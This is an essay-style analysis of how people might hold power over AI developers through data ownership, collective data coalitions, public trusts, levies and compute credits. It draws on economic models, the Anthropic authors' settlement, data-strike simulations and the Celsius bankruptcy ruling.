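The most developed economic case for ownership rests on data being non-rival, meaning that many people can use them at once without using them up. Two carmakers, for example, can train driving software on the same million miles of recordings. Society therefore loses something whenever useful data stay inside one firm. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) ask who should own data if the aim is to have many firms use them without ignoring people's wish for privacy.

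In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm that owns its customers' data uses all of it, because the firm doesn't bear the customers' loss of privacy. It sells little of the data to other firms, because a competitor that had it might drive the firm out of business. *Consumers should own their data*, their plainer account of the model, gives the example of a Tesla driver who owns her driving data and could sell it to both Tesla and Waymo. She would hold some back to protect her privacy, but she wouldn't mind Waymo catching up with Tesla.

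In their 2019 working paper, Jones and Tonetti calculate that a planner who weighed everyone's interests would have firms share 56 per cent of data. Consumers who own their data would sell 49 per cent of it, while firms that own the data would sell only 13 per cent to others. They also measure how well off people are in each case, counting both consumption and privacy. Consumer ownership achieves more than 99 per cent of the planner's result, firm ownership about 93 per cent, and a ban on selling data about 40 per cent. Tonetti warned in an interview with the American Economic Association that a privacy law that stops firms from sharing any data is a very costly way to protect people.

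These are numerical examples, and Jones and Tonetti caution against reading them as estimates for the US economy. They try many other values, and consumer ownership usually does better. But they assume that every firm's data are equally useful to every other firm. CGO's *Is data nonrivalrous?* objects that Tesla may structure its data so differently that recordings from Uber or Waymo would be useless to it. In such cases the gain from selling widely disappears, so the case for ownership is probably stronger for medical scans in a standard format than for one company's sensor logs.

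Jones and Tonetti also assume that consumers cannot promise to sell to one firm only, and this assumption matters more for questions of power. If everyone could bargain freely and make binding promises, the initial ownership of data would hardly matter, because the data would end up with whoever valued them most. A real platform could write a promise of exclusive sale into its terms of service, and most users would click "accept". A statute that created ownership would therefore have to forbid exclusive sales, making the right partly inalienable in Calabresi and Melamed's sense.

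With that rule in place, the driver would gain independence mainly from having more suppliers to choose from, and much less from her own power to refuse. Whether those extra suppliers appeared would also depend on chips and capital, since a small firm with excellent data still has to rent computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

### When other people's data reveal yours

Jones and Tonetti leave out the fact that one person's data often reveal something about another's. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) build their model in *Too Much Data* around this fact and are much more pessimistic about data markets.

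Suppose a company wants to predict the behaviour of two people, A and B, and each would want $100 to reveal everything about herself. Records are imperfect, so A's own records would remove only half of the company's uncertainty about her. If she were the only person in the market, she would ask for $50.

Suppose that A and B are so alike that the records of one predict the other just as well as her own. Once B has sold her records, the company has removed half of its uncertainty about A, and A can do nothing about that. A's own records would remove only another sixth. Refusing to sell would protect only about $17 worth of her privacy, so she will sell for that amount. B is in the same position if A has sold. The company gets both sets of records for about $33, which is less than the $50 it would have paid for one.

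The same formula gives a price of about one cent each for a hundred such people, or a dollar for the whole group. With two people, the price approaches zero only if their records are nearly perfect and reveal nearly the same thing, which is the case Acemoglu and colleagues use to introduce the problem. Real people are less alike. With a correlation of 0.5 between A and B, each would still get about $41. But a large platform can compare A with many millions of people, and some are likely to resemble her closely.

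This low price is not always inefficient. If neither A nor B cares much about privacy, the company gains more from the records than they lose, and the low price only shifts money to the company. The harm is greater if B cares a lot about privacy and would refuse any price on offer, because A sells anyway and B loses privacy without being paid. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey as a sign that people share data for small rewards. Most students surveyed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were willing to hand over three close friends' email addresses for a free pizza, but the friends received nothing.

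Competition between platforms does not solve the problem in the model, and may make it worse. But if A and B both refused the $17 offers, neither would have a reason to accept, because each would again have $50 worth of privacy to protect. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can steer people towards the outcome in which everyone sells. People who could organise a joint refusal might do better, which is one reason some reformers favour data unions.

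Acemoglu and colleagues consider platforms that predict their users' behaviour to sell advertising or set prices. A company that trains a language model wants to learn how people write, and has little interest in predicting the translator's behaviour. Her bargaining position is still no better, because thousands of other people write similar emails. Jones and Tonetti look at image-recognition studies and find that doubling the number of training images cut errors by only about 6 per cent on average. If that is roughly right for other systems, withdrawing one person's records from a collection of billions would make no detectable difference.

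### What one person's share would be worth

If OpenAI had to pay its users 5 per cent of its revenue for their data, each would receive about $2.90 a year, too little to let anyone refuse a bad job. This estimate assumes annual recurring revenue of $70 billion and 1.2 billion weekly users, neither of which is an audited figure. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Even the whole $70 billion, before deducting any of OpenAI's costs, would come to only about $58 per user.

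Real transactions suggest sums of the same order. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to what people write there, and Reddit keeps the money. If it split the money equally among the roughly 73 million people who used the site daily at the end of 2023, each would get about 80 cents a year. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major deals for AI training data and found that only seven paid the people who created the material. The exceptions tend to involve an organisation that could bargain. At *Le Monde*, for example, journalists receive a quarter of the revenue because their union had leverage.

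A defender of ownership could answer that a single company's present revenue is the wrong measure. Jones and Tonetti guess that data account for no more than 5 per cent of the economy. Five per cent of US output, which is about $30 trillion a year, would be more than $4,000 per resident, enough to matter to a poor household. However, most of that value arises outside AI companies, and in Jones and Tonetti's model the money is not a pure gain, because firms know that customers can sell the data they generate and raise prices to capture the extra income. A Tesla, for example, would cost more, and the data payments would roughly make up the difference. People in the model benefit from better and more varied products rather than from the payments themselves.

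Payment for ordinary personal data therefore does poorly on sufficiency. An equal share would also be worth most to the people with the least money, who would have the strongest reason to accept bad terms for it.

### Why authors received more

Authors who sued Anthropic did much better. Andrea Bartz and two other writers brought the case in 2024, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle it. A federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild (2026). Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books, at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of them.

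The $3,000 is before legal fees and costs, and authors and publishers divide it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). An author who shares equally with a publisher may end up with roughly $1,500 for a book. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027, so Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic*, expected about 70 per cent to go out in a first round and the rest later. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) summarises a joint filing of 23 October 2026 in which the two sides told the court that they expected the first payments in the week of 23 November.

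The authors had leverage because they held a property right and could prove that Anthropic had infringed it. A book has a title and a known owner, and Anthropic had kept copies from pirate libraries. American law normally allows damages of between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The owner does not have to prove any loss. For 482,000 books, damages could range from about $360 million to $72 billion. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* puts the company's possible exposure higher, in the hundreds of billions, and says that its library held more than 7 million pirated books. Faced with a trial, Anthropic had good reason to settle for about four times the normal minimum.

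A Reddit user cannot easily show which of her comments a company used. She probably licensed them to Reddit, and no statute sets a price for each comment.

But the settlement gave authors less power over AI than its size suggests. Judge William Alsup had ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, so the authors could not forbid it. Anthropic's mistake was to build its library from pirated copies. The company had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) reports that Alsup found this lawful too. Under his ruling, a developer can buy one copy of a novel, train on it and owe the author nothing more. Some 350 authors opted out of the settlement, many of them hoping to recover more in separate lawsuits, and other courts may take a different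 view of training. The case shows that a clear legal claim can bring in a lot of money, but so far it has not given the authors a right to refuse training.

Developers that prefer to buy permission pay a similar price. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that the publisher HarperCollins licensed books for AI training at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author. The author's share is useful extra income, but most writers would need to license many books at this rate to become financially independent of their publisher.

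### What a model keeps

Refusing to let a company use your data is harder after it has trained its model than before. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch of examples to improve its predictions. Each batch changes many of the same weights, and each change depends on all the earlier ones. By the end, the weights have no separate part that came from the translator's emails and that an engineer could remove.

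If she withdraws her consent, the company can delete her emails and leave them out of the next training run. To remove their effect exactly from the current model, it would generally have to retrain the model without them, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Engineers can also adjust a finished model so that it stops producing certain material. This is much cheaper, but researchers have often recovered knowledge that such adjustments had supposedly removed. If the company has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

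The law mostly accepts this. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. The Anthropic settlement required the company to destroy the pirated files, but not to withdraw its models. Regulators can go further when a company broke the rules from the start. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage firm, to delete facial-recognition models that it had developed with customers' pictures without proper consent. The threat of such a serious penalty may deter other companies, but regulators are unlikely to order the destruction of a model that a billion people use because one of them withdraws consent.

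A person who withholds her data deprives a company of her future data, but the company keeps the benefit of data it has already used, such as her old emails. She has more leverage when the company constantly needs new data, such as the day's news or records of how people use the latest software.

### The dignity objection

Some critics think that people should not be able to sell personal data at all. Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues describe such data as "rights-laden emanations of the person" and deny that they are ordinary commodities. In their view, a medical history or a record of someone's movements remains connected to that person's autonomy and equality even after someone else acquires it. A company with enough records about a person can classify her, influence what she sees, or help decide whether she gets a loan. They therefore want to forbid some uses even if the person nominally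 agreed to them. Most countries ban the sale of votes and kidneys for similar reasons.

One reply is that people already give up their data, mostly in exchange for free services. If the law bans only payment for data, companies will go on collecting it, and the translator will lose privacy without being paid. Another reply is that people sell other things closely tied to them. An actor can license her face and voice to a film studio without losing her dignity, as long as she can limit what the studio does with them. Labour law likewise lets people work for wages but not sell themselves into slavery. By analogy, a person could license her medical scans to a research hospital for five years but could not transfer all future rights in them to a broker.

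This compromise seems better than either a free market or a complete ban, but it answers only part of the objection. If A's genetic data reveal B's risk of disease, A is also selling information about B, and A's consent doesn't settle whether that is acceptable. On this point, the dignity objection and the economics of *Too Much Data* support each other. Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues accept that data have become a factor of production and that someone has to decide who benefits. They don't oppose sharing the wealth that data produce, but they don't want a person's protection to depend on the price she can get for her data.

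### Individual control and concentration

The legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argues in *Why Data Should Be Shared* (2025) that individual rights over data do little about concentrated power. He says privacy laws such as the GDPR routinely fail to reduce concentration because many people care about their data but few take the trouble to exercise control. Ownership could make things worse, because only a company with a large legal department could manage to negotiate a licence with every person whose data it wanted, which would put new firms at a disadvantage. He would instead have the law require large firms to give others access to data, especially non-personal data. He points to a 1950s American antitrust settlement that required the telephone company AT&T to let US firms use its transistor patents for free, which he credits with helping to start Silicon Valley.

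The point about effort is hard to dispute, but how much it matters depends on what happens when people do nothing. Under Meta's opt-out, a user who ignores the notice supplies training data. In 2021 Apple began to require apps on its phones to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and by most estimates a majority refused. Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Individual choices can evidently hurt a very large company if refusing takes one tap. But they had this effect because Apple controls the phones, so the episode also shows one large company using its position against another.

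Mayer-Schönberger treats ownership as an obstacle to access, but in Jones and Tonetti's model, consumer ownership widens access because firms that own data hoard them. The disagreement is partly about transaction costs. Jones and Tonetti assume an intermediary that gathers data from consumers and resells them without keeping a profit, so a start-up doesn't have to negotiate with a million drivers. If such intermediaries cannot operate cheaply, Mayer-Schönberger is probably right about personal data. For the readings of a wind turbine or a tractor, his access rule looks better either way, since nobody's privacy is at stake.

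A duty to share data would still leave the translator with nothing of her own to withhold. It might give her more providers to choose from, though the firms with the most chips could make the most use of any data the law opened up. The Data Act combines the two approaches by letting users decide who gets the data while barring gatekeepers from receiving it. But each user has to make a request, and the data from one farmer's tractor gives a start-up very little to work with.

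## Collective holding of data

One person's consent or refusal has almost no effect on what a developer can make, but a large group's decision can change it. A thousand farmers who pooled their tractor data, for example, might give the start-up enough to build a product. Pooling also makes a sale practical, because AI laboratories buy in bulk and, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note, individuals fall below their minimum purchase. A group can also more easily organise the joint refusal that would have protected A and B in *Too Much Data*.

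A data intermediary is an organisation, such as a union, cooperative or trust, that holds or negotiates data rights for many people. Its members gain from joining only if an AI developer would be worse off without their data.

### What a group can threaten to withhold

A group's bargaining power is roughly the developer's loss if the group withdraws, after the developer has replaced what it can. Replacements may come from other people, from data the developer collected earlier, or from synthetic data, which AI models generate. Suppose that losing the group's data would cost the developer *D* a year if it did nothing, and that by spending *C* it can make good a share *r* of that loss. The most it should be willing to pay the group is then

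(1 − *r*) × *D* + *C*

How much of this the group gets depends on how badly each side needs a deal. The examples below assume an equal split and use invented figures.

Suppose the freelance translator joins 5,000 colleagues who work between English and Spanish, and their corrected translations would be worth $20 million a year to a developer. For $500,000, the developer could recover 95 per cent of that value by using United Nations documents, film subtitles, other translators and its own model's output instead. It should therefore pay the group at most $1.5 million, which is the $1 million of value it can't replace plus the $500,000 it would spend on substitutes. If the group negotiated half of that, each translator would receive $150, which is too little to let anyone turn down work.

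Suppose 200 translators of Faroese, a language with fewer than 100,000 speakers, hold most of the good medical and legal translations. The market is so small that their work is worth only $2 million a year to the same developer. But if the developer can replace only 20 per cent of that value, at a cost of $100,000, it should pay them up to $1.7 million, more than it would pay the much larger Spanish group. If they received half of that, each would get $4,250, enough to refuse a bad client or two. However, they could bargain only over new work, not over translations the developer had already trained on.

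The Faroese group is also fragile. If 50 members sold separately, the developer might replace 70 per cent of the value for the same $100,000, and the most it would pay the others would fall to $700,000. Each member therefore has a reason to sell early while the others hold out. The group could require its members to sell only through it, but it could not bind outsiders. A university that published a large free collection of Faroese translations, even with good intentions, would weaken the group just as much.

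### Simulated strikes

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated withdrawals of this kind from a film recommender, a much simpler system than today's language models. They took a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people, deleted the ratings of randomly chosen users and retrained the system. They then measured the share of each person's highly rated films that still came at the top of that person's list.

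The score was 77.4 per cent with everyone's data and fell to 76.7 per cent when 30 per cent of users went on strike. Ranking films by their average rating scored about 76 per cent, so the strike removed half the benefit of personal recommendations. In a dataset 20 times as large, a strike by the same share of users removed 37 per cent of the benefit.

Much of this damage fell on the strikers, who had deleted the history that the system needed to serve them. People who did not strike lost 25.4 per cent of the benefit in the smaller dataset but only 4.2 per cent in the larger one, which still contained many people with the strikers' tastes. Strikes by distinctive groups had more effect on people like themselves. When half the users under 18 struck, accuracy for the other under-18s fell nine times as much as for everyone else, though both falls were well below 1 per cent. A boycott, in which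 30 per cent of users left the service, cut the score to 53.9, mainly because the measure counts a departed user as receiving no good recommendations, and companies would probably also count lost customers as a loss.

Thirty per cent of Netflix's subscribers was about 55 million people when Quartz reported on the research. The simulation also assumed that the company would retrain without the deleted ratings. According to *Data Leverage* (2020), a later framework for such campaigns, the success of a strike depends on how well regulation can force companies to retrain without deleted data. At present, regulators rarely try to force them.

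### Bargaining coalitions

Nicholas Vincent has since argued for permanent organisations. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people in one field, such as journalists or medical researchers, form a joint venture and put their data under its control. Members would also block routes by which developers could take the same material without permission. Their representatives would then negotiate payment, permitted uses and what the developer must report, and could refuse on behalf of all members. Members would keep any copyright they have but delegate the power to license it, and would receive the payments.

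Matthew Prewitt, one of the three, goes further in an essay that P2P Foundation's *Data Coalitions* summarises. He thinks communities should govern data democratically and individuals should not own them at all, because individual ownership would be like thousands of people "owning different threads in the same blanket". This approach accounts for the fact that B's records reveal information about A, but it also means a majority could license records that A would rather keep private.

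The economic argument for coalitions starts from the fact that competition pushes the price of anything that costs nothing to copy towards zero. The gains from information therefore go to whoever has the capital to exploit it. Vincent and colleagues conclude that publishing everything openly would help the richest firms most. They warn of a "capital singularity", in which money and information end up with a few actors or even one. The point about copying is standard economics, but the singularity is an extrapolation, and their position paper offers no measurements to support it.

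Coalitions could also damage open knowledge. Wikipedia is useful because anyone may copy it, and if volunteers start withholding their work to preserve its price, students and small developers will lose access along with the largest companies. The paper suggests licences that leave data free for everyone except market leaders. That would keep most of the benefit, provided that someone could stop small firms from passing the data on to large ones.

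Competition law is a more immediate obstacle, because sellers who agree on a price normally form an illegal cartel. Employees are exempt, so the Writers Guild of America could lawfully strike for 148 days in 2023, and it won limits on how studios use AI. Freelance translators and publishers generally have no exemption, so under the proposal governments would create a "safe harbor", a rule declaring their coalitions lawful. According to a footnote in the proposal, collective action can itself create unhealthy "labor cartel" conditions.

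ASCAP, which licenses songs for a large share of American composers and publishers, has operated under an antitrust settlement since 1941. The settlement now requires ASCAP to license anyone who applies, and a federal judge sets the fee if ASCAP and the applicant cannot agree. Songwriters get paid, but ASCAP cannot refuse a license, so it works under what Calabresi and Melamed call a liability rule. A data coalition on the same terms could bring in income but could not stop a developer from using its members' data.

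### Licensing collectives in 2026

Publishers have begun to build collectives with more modest powers. *PLS offers new collective AI licensing opportunity to publishers* (Publishers' Licensing Services, 2026) announced a British scheme that publishers can opt into while still making their own deals. AI companies would pay a fee for an online store of texts, which they could use to train models or consult when answering questions. *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reported at the launch in March that the Copyright Licensing Agency, which built the store, was only in early discussions with AI companies.

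In the same month in the United States, the News/Media Alliance, which represents about 2,200 news publishers, reached a deal with the AI start-up Bria. *Publishers launch collective AI content licensing deal with Bria* (Human2AI, 2026) reports that Bria supplies articles to AI assistants inside banks, law firms and hospitals. Bria keeps half the revenue and divides the other half among publishers according to which articles contributed to each answer. Digiday reports that the Alliance wrote a template contract, which each publisher signs separately. This saves legal fees but adds little bargaining power, because a publisher that rejects the terms does so alone. The publishers' half of the revenue may also be small, since Bria is a start-up.

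The RSL (Really Simple Licensing) Collective, a non-profit, wants AI companies to pay a royalty each time their systems use a publisher's work in an answer. According to Digiday, the collective will keep a cut of the royalties. WAN-IFRA (2026) quotes one of its representatives as saying that AI companies could "just do one deal with the collective" instead of 100,000. Three large network companies have agreed to check which crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, have permission. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing*, doubts that the licences are clearly enforceable and sees an antitrust risk in the collective itself.

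None of these groups can bargain well if developers may lawfully take the material anyway. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even publishers may have little power if the industry can do without licences. In Britain, neither the courts nor Parliament had settled by spring whether training requires a licence, according to Mondaq's *Copyright Owners v AI Developers* (2026). Almost 40 independent publishers therefore tried another form of collective pressure in February, sending coordinated legal claims to several developers.

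Publishers may also not pass the money they receive on to authors. News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026) describes research by Clementine Collett, who interviewed 19 representatives of creative industry bodies. A few publishers are reportedly earning millions from AI deals that authors cannot opt out of, and some writers see only vague or anonymous entries on their royalty statements. Bloomsbury reportedly lets authors choose whether to take part and offers them 20 per cent, while HarperCollins pays 50 per cent.

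An intermediary strong enough to bargain with a developer is also in a strong position when it bargains with its own members. To protect themselves, members would need to see the contracts, elect the negotiators and be able to leave with their data. If the translator could not leave with their data, they would depend on the cooperative instead of the developer.

Membership in a coalition meets some of the four tests better than others. Its security depends on the underlying copyright or contract right. The group can refuse without a developer's cooperation, but usually needs it to find out whether the developer complied. The payment may be sufficient for the Faroese translators but not for the Spanish ones. Persistence is doubtful even for the Faroese group, because each archive it sells and each improvement in synthetic data makes next year's work easier to replace.

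### A public trust for web data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public national trust that would bargain for everyone. The trust would copy the web, clean the data and license them to commercial developers for a percentage of revenue. People could add their records from email or social media, or the government could order the platforms to transfer them. Trustees with a duty to the public would control the data and could refuse to license them to a developer. The royalties would go into funds for groups such as artists, much as Canada redistributes a levy on cassettes and CDs. The translator would receive money only if a fund covered her work, and under compulsory transfer she could not keep her records out.

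A trust has little to sell if developers can copy the web for themselves, and the proposal treats a general ban on such copying as infeasible. Developers would instead promise to train only on the trust's data, in exchange for benefits or under regulatory pressure. To check this, the trust would hide pairs of questions and answers in the data. A model trained on them should give the hidden answer when asked the matching question.

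The developer would also hand over saved copies of the model from successive stages of training, with a record of the data used between one copy and the next. The trust would rerun some stages to check whether the developer had used any other data. Finally, a cloud company would confirm that the model on sale was the one the trust had examined.

Chan and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether anyone could hide the pairs reliably, and that they had no answer for a developer that runs the finished model on its own machines and shows nobody the weights. They also feared that a government might force the trust to release private data to its intelligence services, or to remove politically inconvenient facts. They recommended giving the trust independence like a central bank's and using part of the royalties to cover its costs.

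They argued for acting early, before synthetic data made human writing less important. No government has created such a trust. Developers have instead bought access privately from the owners of large archives, and some control over the rest of the web has passed to companies that manage its traffic. According to Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Cloudflare carries about a fifth of that traffic and now blocks AI crawlers by default. This gives website owners a practical way to refuse crawlers, but it depends on a setting that Cloudflare, a private company, can change.

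### Rent instead of permission

Under a levy, developers may use the data but must pay. The classic argument for such a charge comes from Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Paine held that the earth was originally the common property of humanity. He accepted that farmers own what their labour adds, but because the improvement can't be separated from the soil, private ownership had come to cover both and had deprived everyone else of a natural inheritance. He concluded that each landowner owed the community a ground rent. He proposed to collect it through a 10 per cent tax on inherited property and to pay every person £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50, as a right and not as charity.

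AI developers add chips and engineering to a stock of writing that whole societies produced, and nobody can say exactly how much of a model's value comes from each. Under a data rent, the state would charge developers for every gigabyte they train on and divide the proceeds equally among residents. The state would hold the right to collect the rent, and residents would have a statutory right to a share. Neither residents nor other suppliers of data could use the right to a share to refuse developers anything.

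Paine's argument applies only partly to data. A fence shuts out the people who used to graze a field, but the translator still has her translations after a developer has trained on them. She is worse off only if she loses clients to the model. A defender of the rent can base the claim on that loss, but the size of the loss has little to do with how many gigabytes the developer used.

Charging by volume could also be very hard on small developers. Suppose companies train ten large models a year on 50 terabytes of text each. To pay each of 340 million Americans $100, the government would have to charge $68,000 a gigabyte, or $3.4 billion a model. At that rate, a university training a small model on 100 gigabytes would owe $6.8 million.

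A levy on revenue would avoid this. Five per cent of OpenAI's reported $70 billion would be about $10 per American, and people in other countries, who wrote much of the text, would get nothing. Residents could spend the money without any developer's cooperation, and nobody could buy up their entitlements. But the sum would be far too small to make anyone independent, and a legislature could reduce it, as Congress did with food stamps.

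Two related proposals appeared in Europe in 2026. Mistral, a French AI developer, called for a European content levy, and in November Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposed a collective payment to creators tied to the training of models. Open Future argues that licensing cannot cover most of the material in a training set, and that existing deals are between the largest developers and the largest rightholders. A developer might support a levy because paying it could remove the risk that rightholders will sue or refuse permission, which could be worth more to the developer than the money.

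### Developers with several sources of data

Google would be harder for any of these groups to pressure than a start-up. Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism at the Open Markets Institute, says that a large developer combines records from its own products with material it licenses, pages it copies from the web, and synthetic data. Google has more than 500 million users on each of 15 products. If publishers withdrew their articles, it would still have searches and the 500 hours of video that users upload to YouTube every minute.

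Radsch doubts that synthetic data will close the gap between large and small developers, because good synthetic data come from good models, which so far have needed large amounts of the other three kinds of data. Her working paper traces how these advantages reinforce one another but does not measure how much each contributes. She also found that exclusive licences are extremely rare, so smaller developers can license the same archives if they can afford to.

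The largest firms may be willing to pay less for a group's data than smaller firms, because they can replace more of it themselves. Suppose the Faroese translations are worth $2 million a year to both Google and a start-up, and that Google can replace 80 per cent of their value for $100,000 because it already has Faroese searches and videos. Google should pay at most $500,000, while the start-up, which can replace only 20 per cent for the same amount, should pay up to $1.7 million. If the translators ask everyone for $1 million, only the start-up will buy. A group that wants to check the largest firms' power would have to give smaller ones a discount or refuse to sell to the largest.

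Google can also make it hard for publishers to refuse. Radsch reported in January 2026 that publishers could not keep their pages out of Google's AI-written search summaries without risking their place in ordinary search results, and in many countries Google handles more than 85 per cent of searches. Confidentiality clauses also make collective bargaining harder, because they keep publishers from comparing prices.

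Giving data to a competitor may therefore work better than withholding it from an incumbent. A newcomer gains far more from its first records than a company with plenty of data loses when the same records are withheld. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, simulated such donations for two recommendation systems and two systems that classified images or text. When 20 per cent of users gave their data to a small company, its system achieved at least 80 per cent of the improvement it could have gained from everyone's data.

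A cooperative could organise thousands of European users to request copies of their data under the GDPR at the same time and pass the data to a newcomer. In the simulations, however, the small company could train its system as easily as the large one could. A real newcomer would still have to obtain the chips.

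## Compute credits, shares of capacity and owned hardware

Any number of companies can use the same data at once, but processing time used by one company is unavailable to the others. Someone with a firm claim on processing time therefore has something others want and cannot copy, which makes compute more promising to own than a record of one's clicks. The best-known advocate of giving everyone a share of compute is Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which sells access to AI models running in data centres.

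### Altman's universal basic compute

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that AI would shift power from labour to capital, and proposed taxing companies and land to share out the wealth. In May 2024, he suggested on the All-In podcast that "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than a universal basic income (transcribed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*). Everyone would get a share of the compute behind GPT-7, a model that did not yet exist, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research.

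Sam Altman's February 2025 essay *Three Observations* raised the possibility of a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. He called the idea strange-sounding and added that simply making AI very cheap might have the same effect.

Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes Altman's July 2025 proposal, on Theo Von's podcast, to give each of the world's eight billion people a trillion tokens. Tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words, that AI companies use to measure customers' usage. People could use, sell or pool their tokens, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*. Altman can hardly have meant the number literally. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 160,000 per person on Earth. At that rate, it would need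 about half a million years to supply everyone with a trillion.

In March 2026 Altman described a more ordinary arrangement, in which intelligence is a basic utility like water or electricity (Fortune, 2026). Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* reports his warning that if there is too little of it, either the price rises and AI goes to the rich, or society makes "central planning decisions" about who may use it, which he thinks almost always go badly. His answer was to flood the market. This fits badly with a compute budget, which would itself be a planned allocation. Metered customers would also own none of the capacity they use.

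In 2026 Altman returned to the idea of ownership, saying that he no longer believed in a universal basic income as much as he once had and now favoured "collective ownership" in compute, equities or something else (Weeks, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*). Weeks objects that private schemes of this kind would make people dependent on corporations, and that real redistribution takes legislation and progressive taxes. OpenAI's published plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), does little to answer this objection. It calls for a broad distribution of power and promises everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", meaning an AI system with general abilities, but offers no one a legal claim to keep it.

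Altman presented most of these ideas as speculation, and his remarks cover several kinds of holding that would protect people very differently. A credit with one provider is a claim to a stated amount of processing on that company's machines. A credit that many providers accept works like a food voucher, in that the holder chooses the provider and the state presumably pays. Someone with title to a fraction of a data centre owns part of the machines, although a company runs them. A person can also buy a computer and keep it at home.

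### What a credit leaves to the provider

OpenAI already sells prepaid credits to software developers. Under its terms, the credits have expired after a year and buyers have not been allowed to transfer them, so buyers could not have resold or donated them as Altman imagined.

Suppose a law gives the freelance translator 1,000 OpenAI credits a year and forbids the company to cancel them. She is more secure than a monthly subscriber, but OpenAI can still reduce what her credits are worth. If it charges one credit to translate a page this year and two next year, her credits buy half as much. It could also keep the price the same and give her a smaller model. It could serve paying customers first, so that her pages come back the next morning, or forbid a kind of work she depends on. It could also ask for identity documents she doesn't have. Since 2025 OpenAI has required developers to verify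 their identity with a government document to use some of its advanced models.

OpenAI could have a good reason for any of these changes. Electricity prices go up, and identity checks help catch fraudsters. A court would therefore struggle to distinguish an honest change from an attempt to make the credits worthless. A statute could help by defining a credit as time on a stated class of chip and giving holders the same place in the queue and the same permitted uses as paying customers. Even then, the credit would fail the usability test for the same reason as her subscription.

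A credit that several providers must accept does better, because she can take her pages elsewhere if one of them doubles its price. Without a duty to accept the credits, providers could refuse them, as landlords in many parts of the United States may refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Some of those families cannot find a home before their voucher expires. There would also have to be enough providers to give her a real choice, and she would depend on the legislature for next year's credits, much as food-stamp recipients do.

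If a compute credit is stated in dollars, it is hard to see why the state shouldn't give people cash, which they could spend on AI or anything else. The best argument for a credit is that it can promise a fixed amount of processing whatever the price. If chips became scarce, recipients would still get that amount and the issuer would bear the extra cost. Altman's fear that scarce AI will go to the rich is a good reason to want this kind of credit, but the prospect of scarcity also gives the issuer a reason not to offer it.

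### Who owns what is in the account

Whether an account holder owns anything becomes urgent when the company goes bankrupt. Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender, filed for bankruptcy in July 2022. Its Earn programme, which paid customers "rewards" on coins they deposited, had about 600,000 accounts holding coins worth about $4.2 billion. Many customers believed the coins were still theirs and wanted them back. In January 2023 Judge Martin Glenn of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York ruled in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Ownership of Earn Account Assets* that the coins belonged to Celsius. The customers were unsecured creditors, who share what remains after those with stronger claims have been paid.

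Glenn based this on the terms of use. The first version, from 2018, contained nothing about Celsius taking ownership. From the fifth version onwards, customers granted the company "all right and title" to what they deposited. Celsius had reserved the power to change the terms from the start, and treated continued use of the platform as consent. For the sixth version, it also required existing customers to click to accept, and suspended the accounts of those who had not done so within two weeks. Someone who had joined under the first version could therefore give up ownership of her coins by clicking to accept in a pop-up window. Glenn sympathised with customers who had not read the terms, but he held that New York law bound them anyway and that online commerce needs this certainty.

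The customers argued that they had kept ownership because the terms repeatedly called their deposits loans. Glenn replied that people who lend coins to a company are also its creditors. The customers also relied on public statements by Celsius's chief executive, but none of them had put those statements into evidence. The ruling created only a presumption, which individual customers could still try to rebut with their own defences (Morrison Foerster, 2023). It did not decide who owned the coins in Celsius's separate custody accounts, whose terms left title with the customer. Even if the Earn customers had won, they would not have been repaid in full, because Celsius no longer had enough coins to repay everyone.

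A holder of compute credits would probably be in a weaker position than the Earn customers, who had at least handed over coins that existed. A provider that issues credits only promises to run jobs later, so if it goes bankrupt, the holder has no specific property to claim. The court might sell the data centre to a buyer who need not honour the credits, leaving the holder with a claim for their value against a company that cannot pay.

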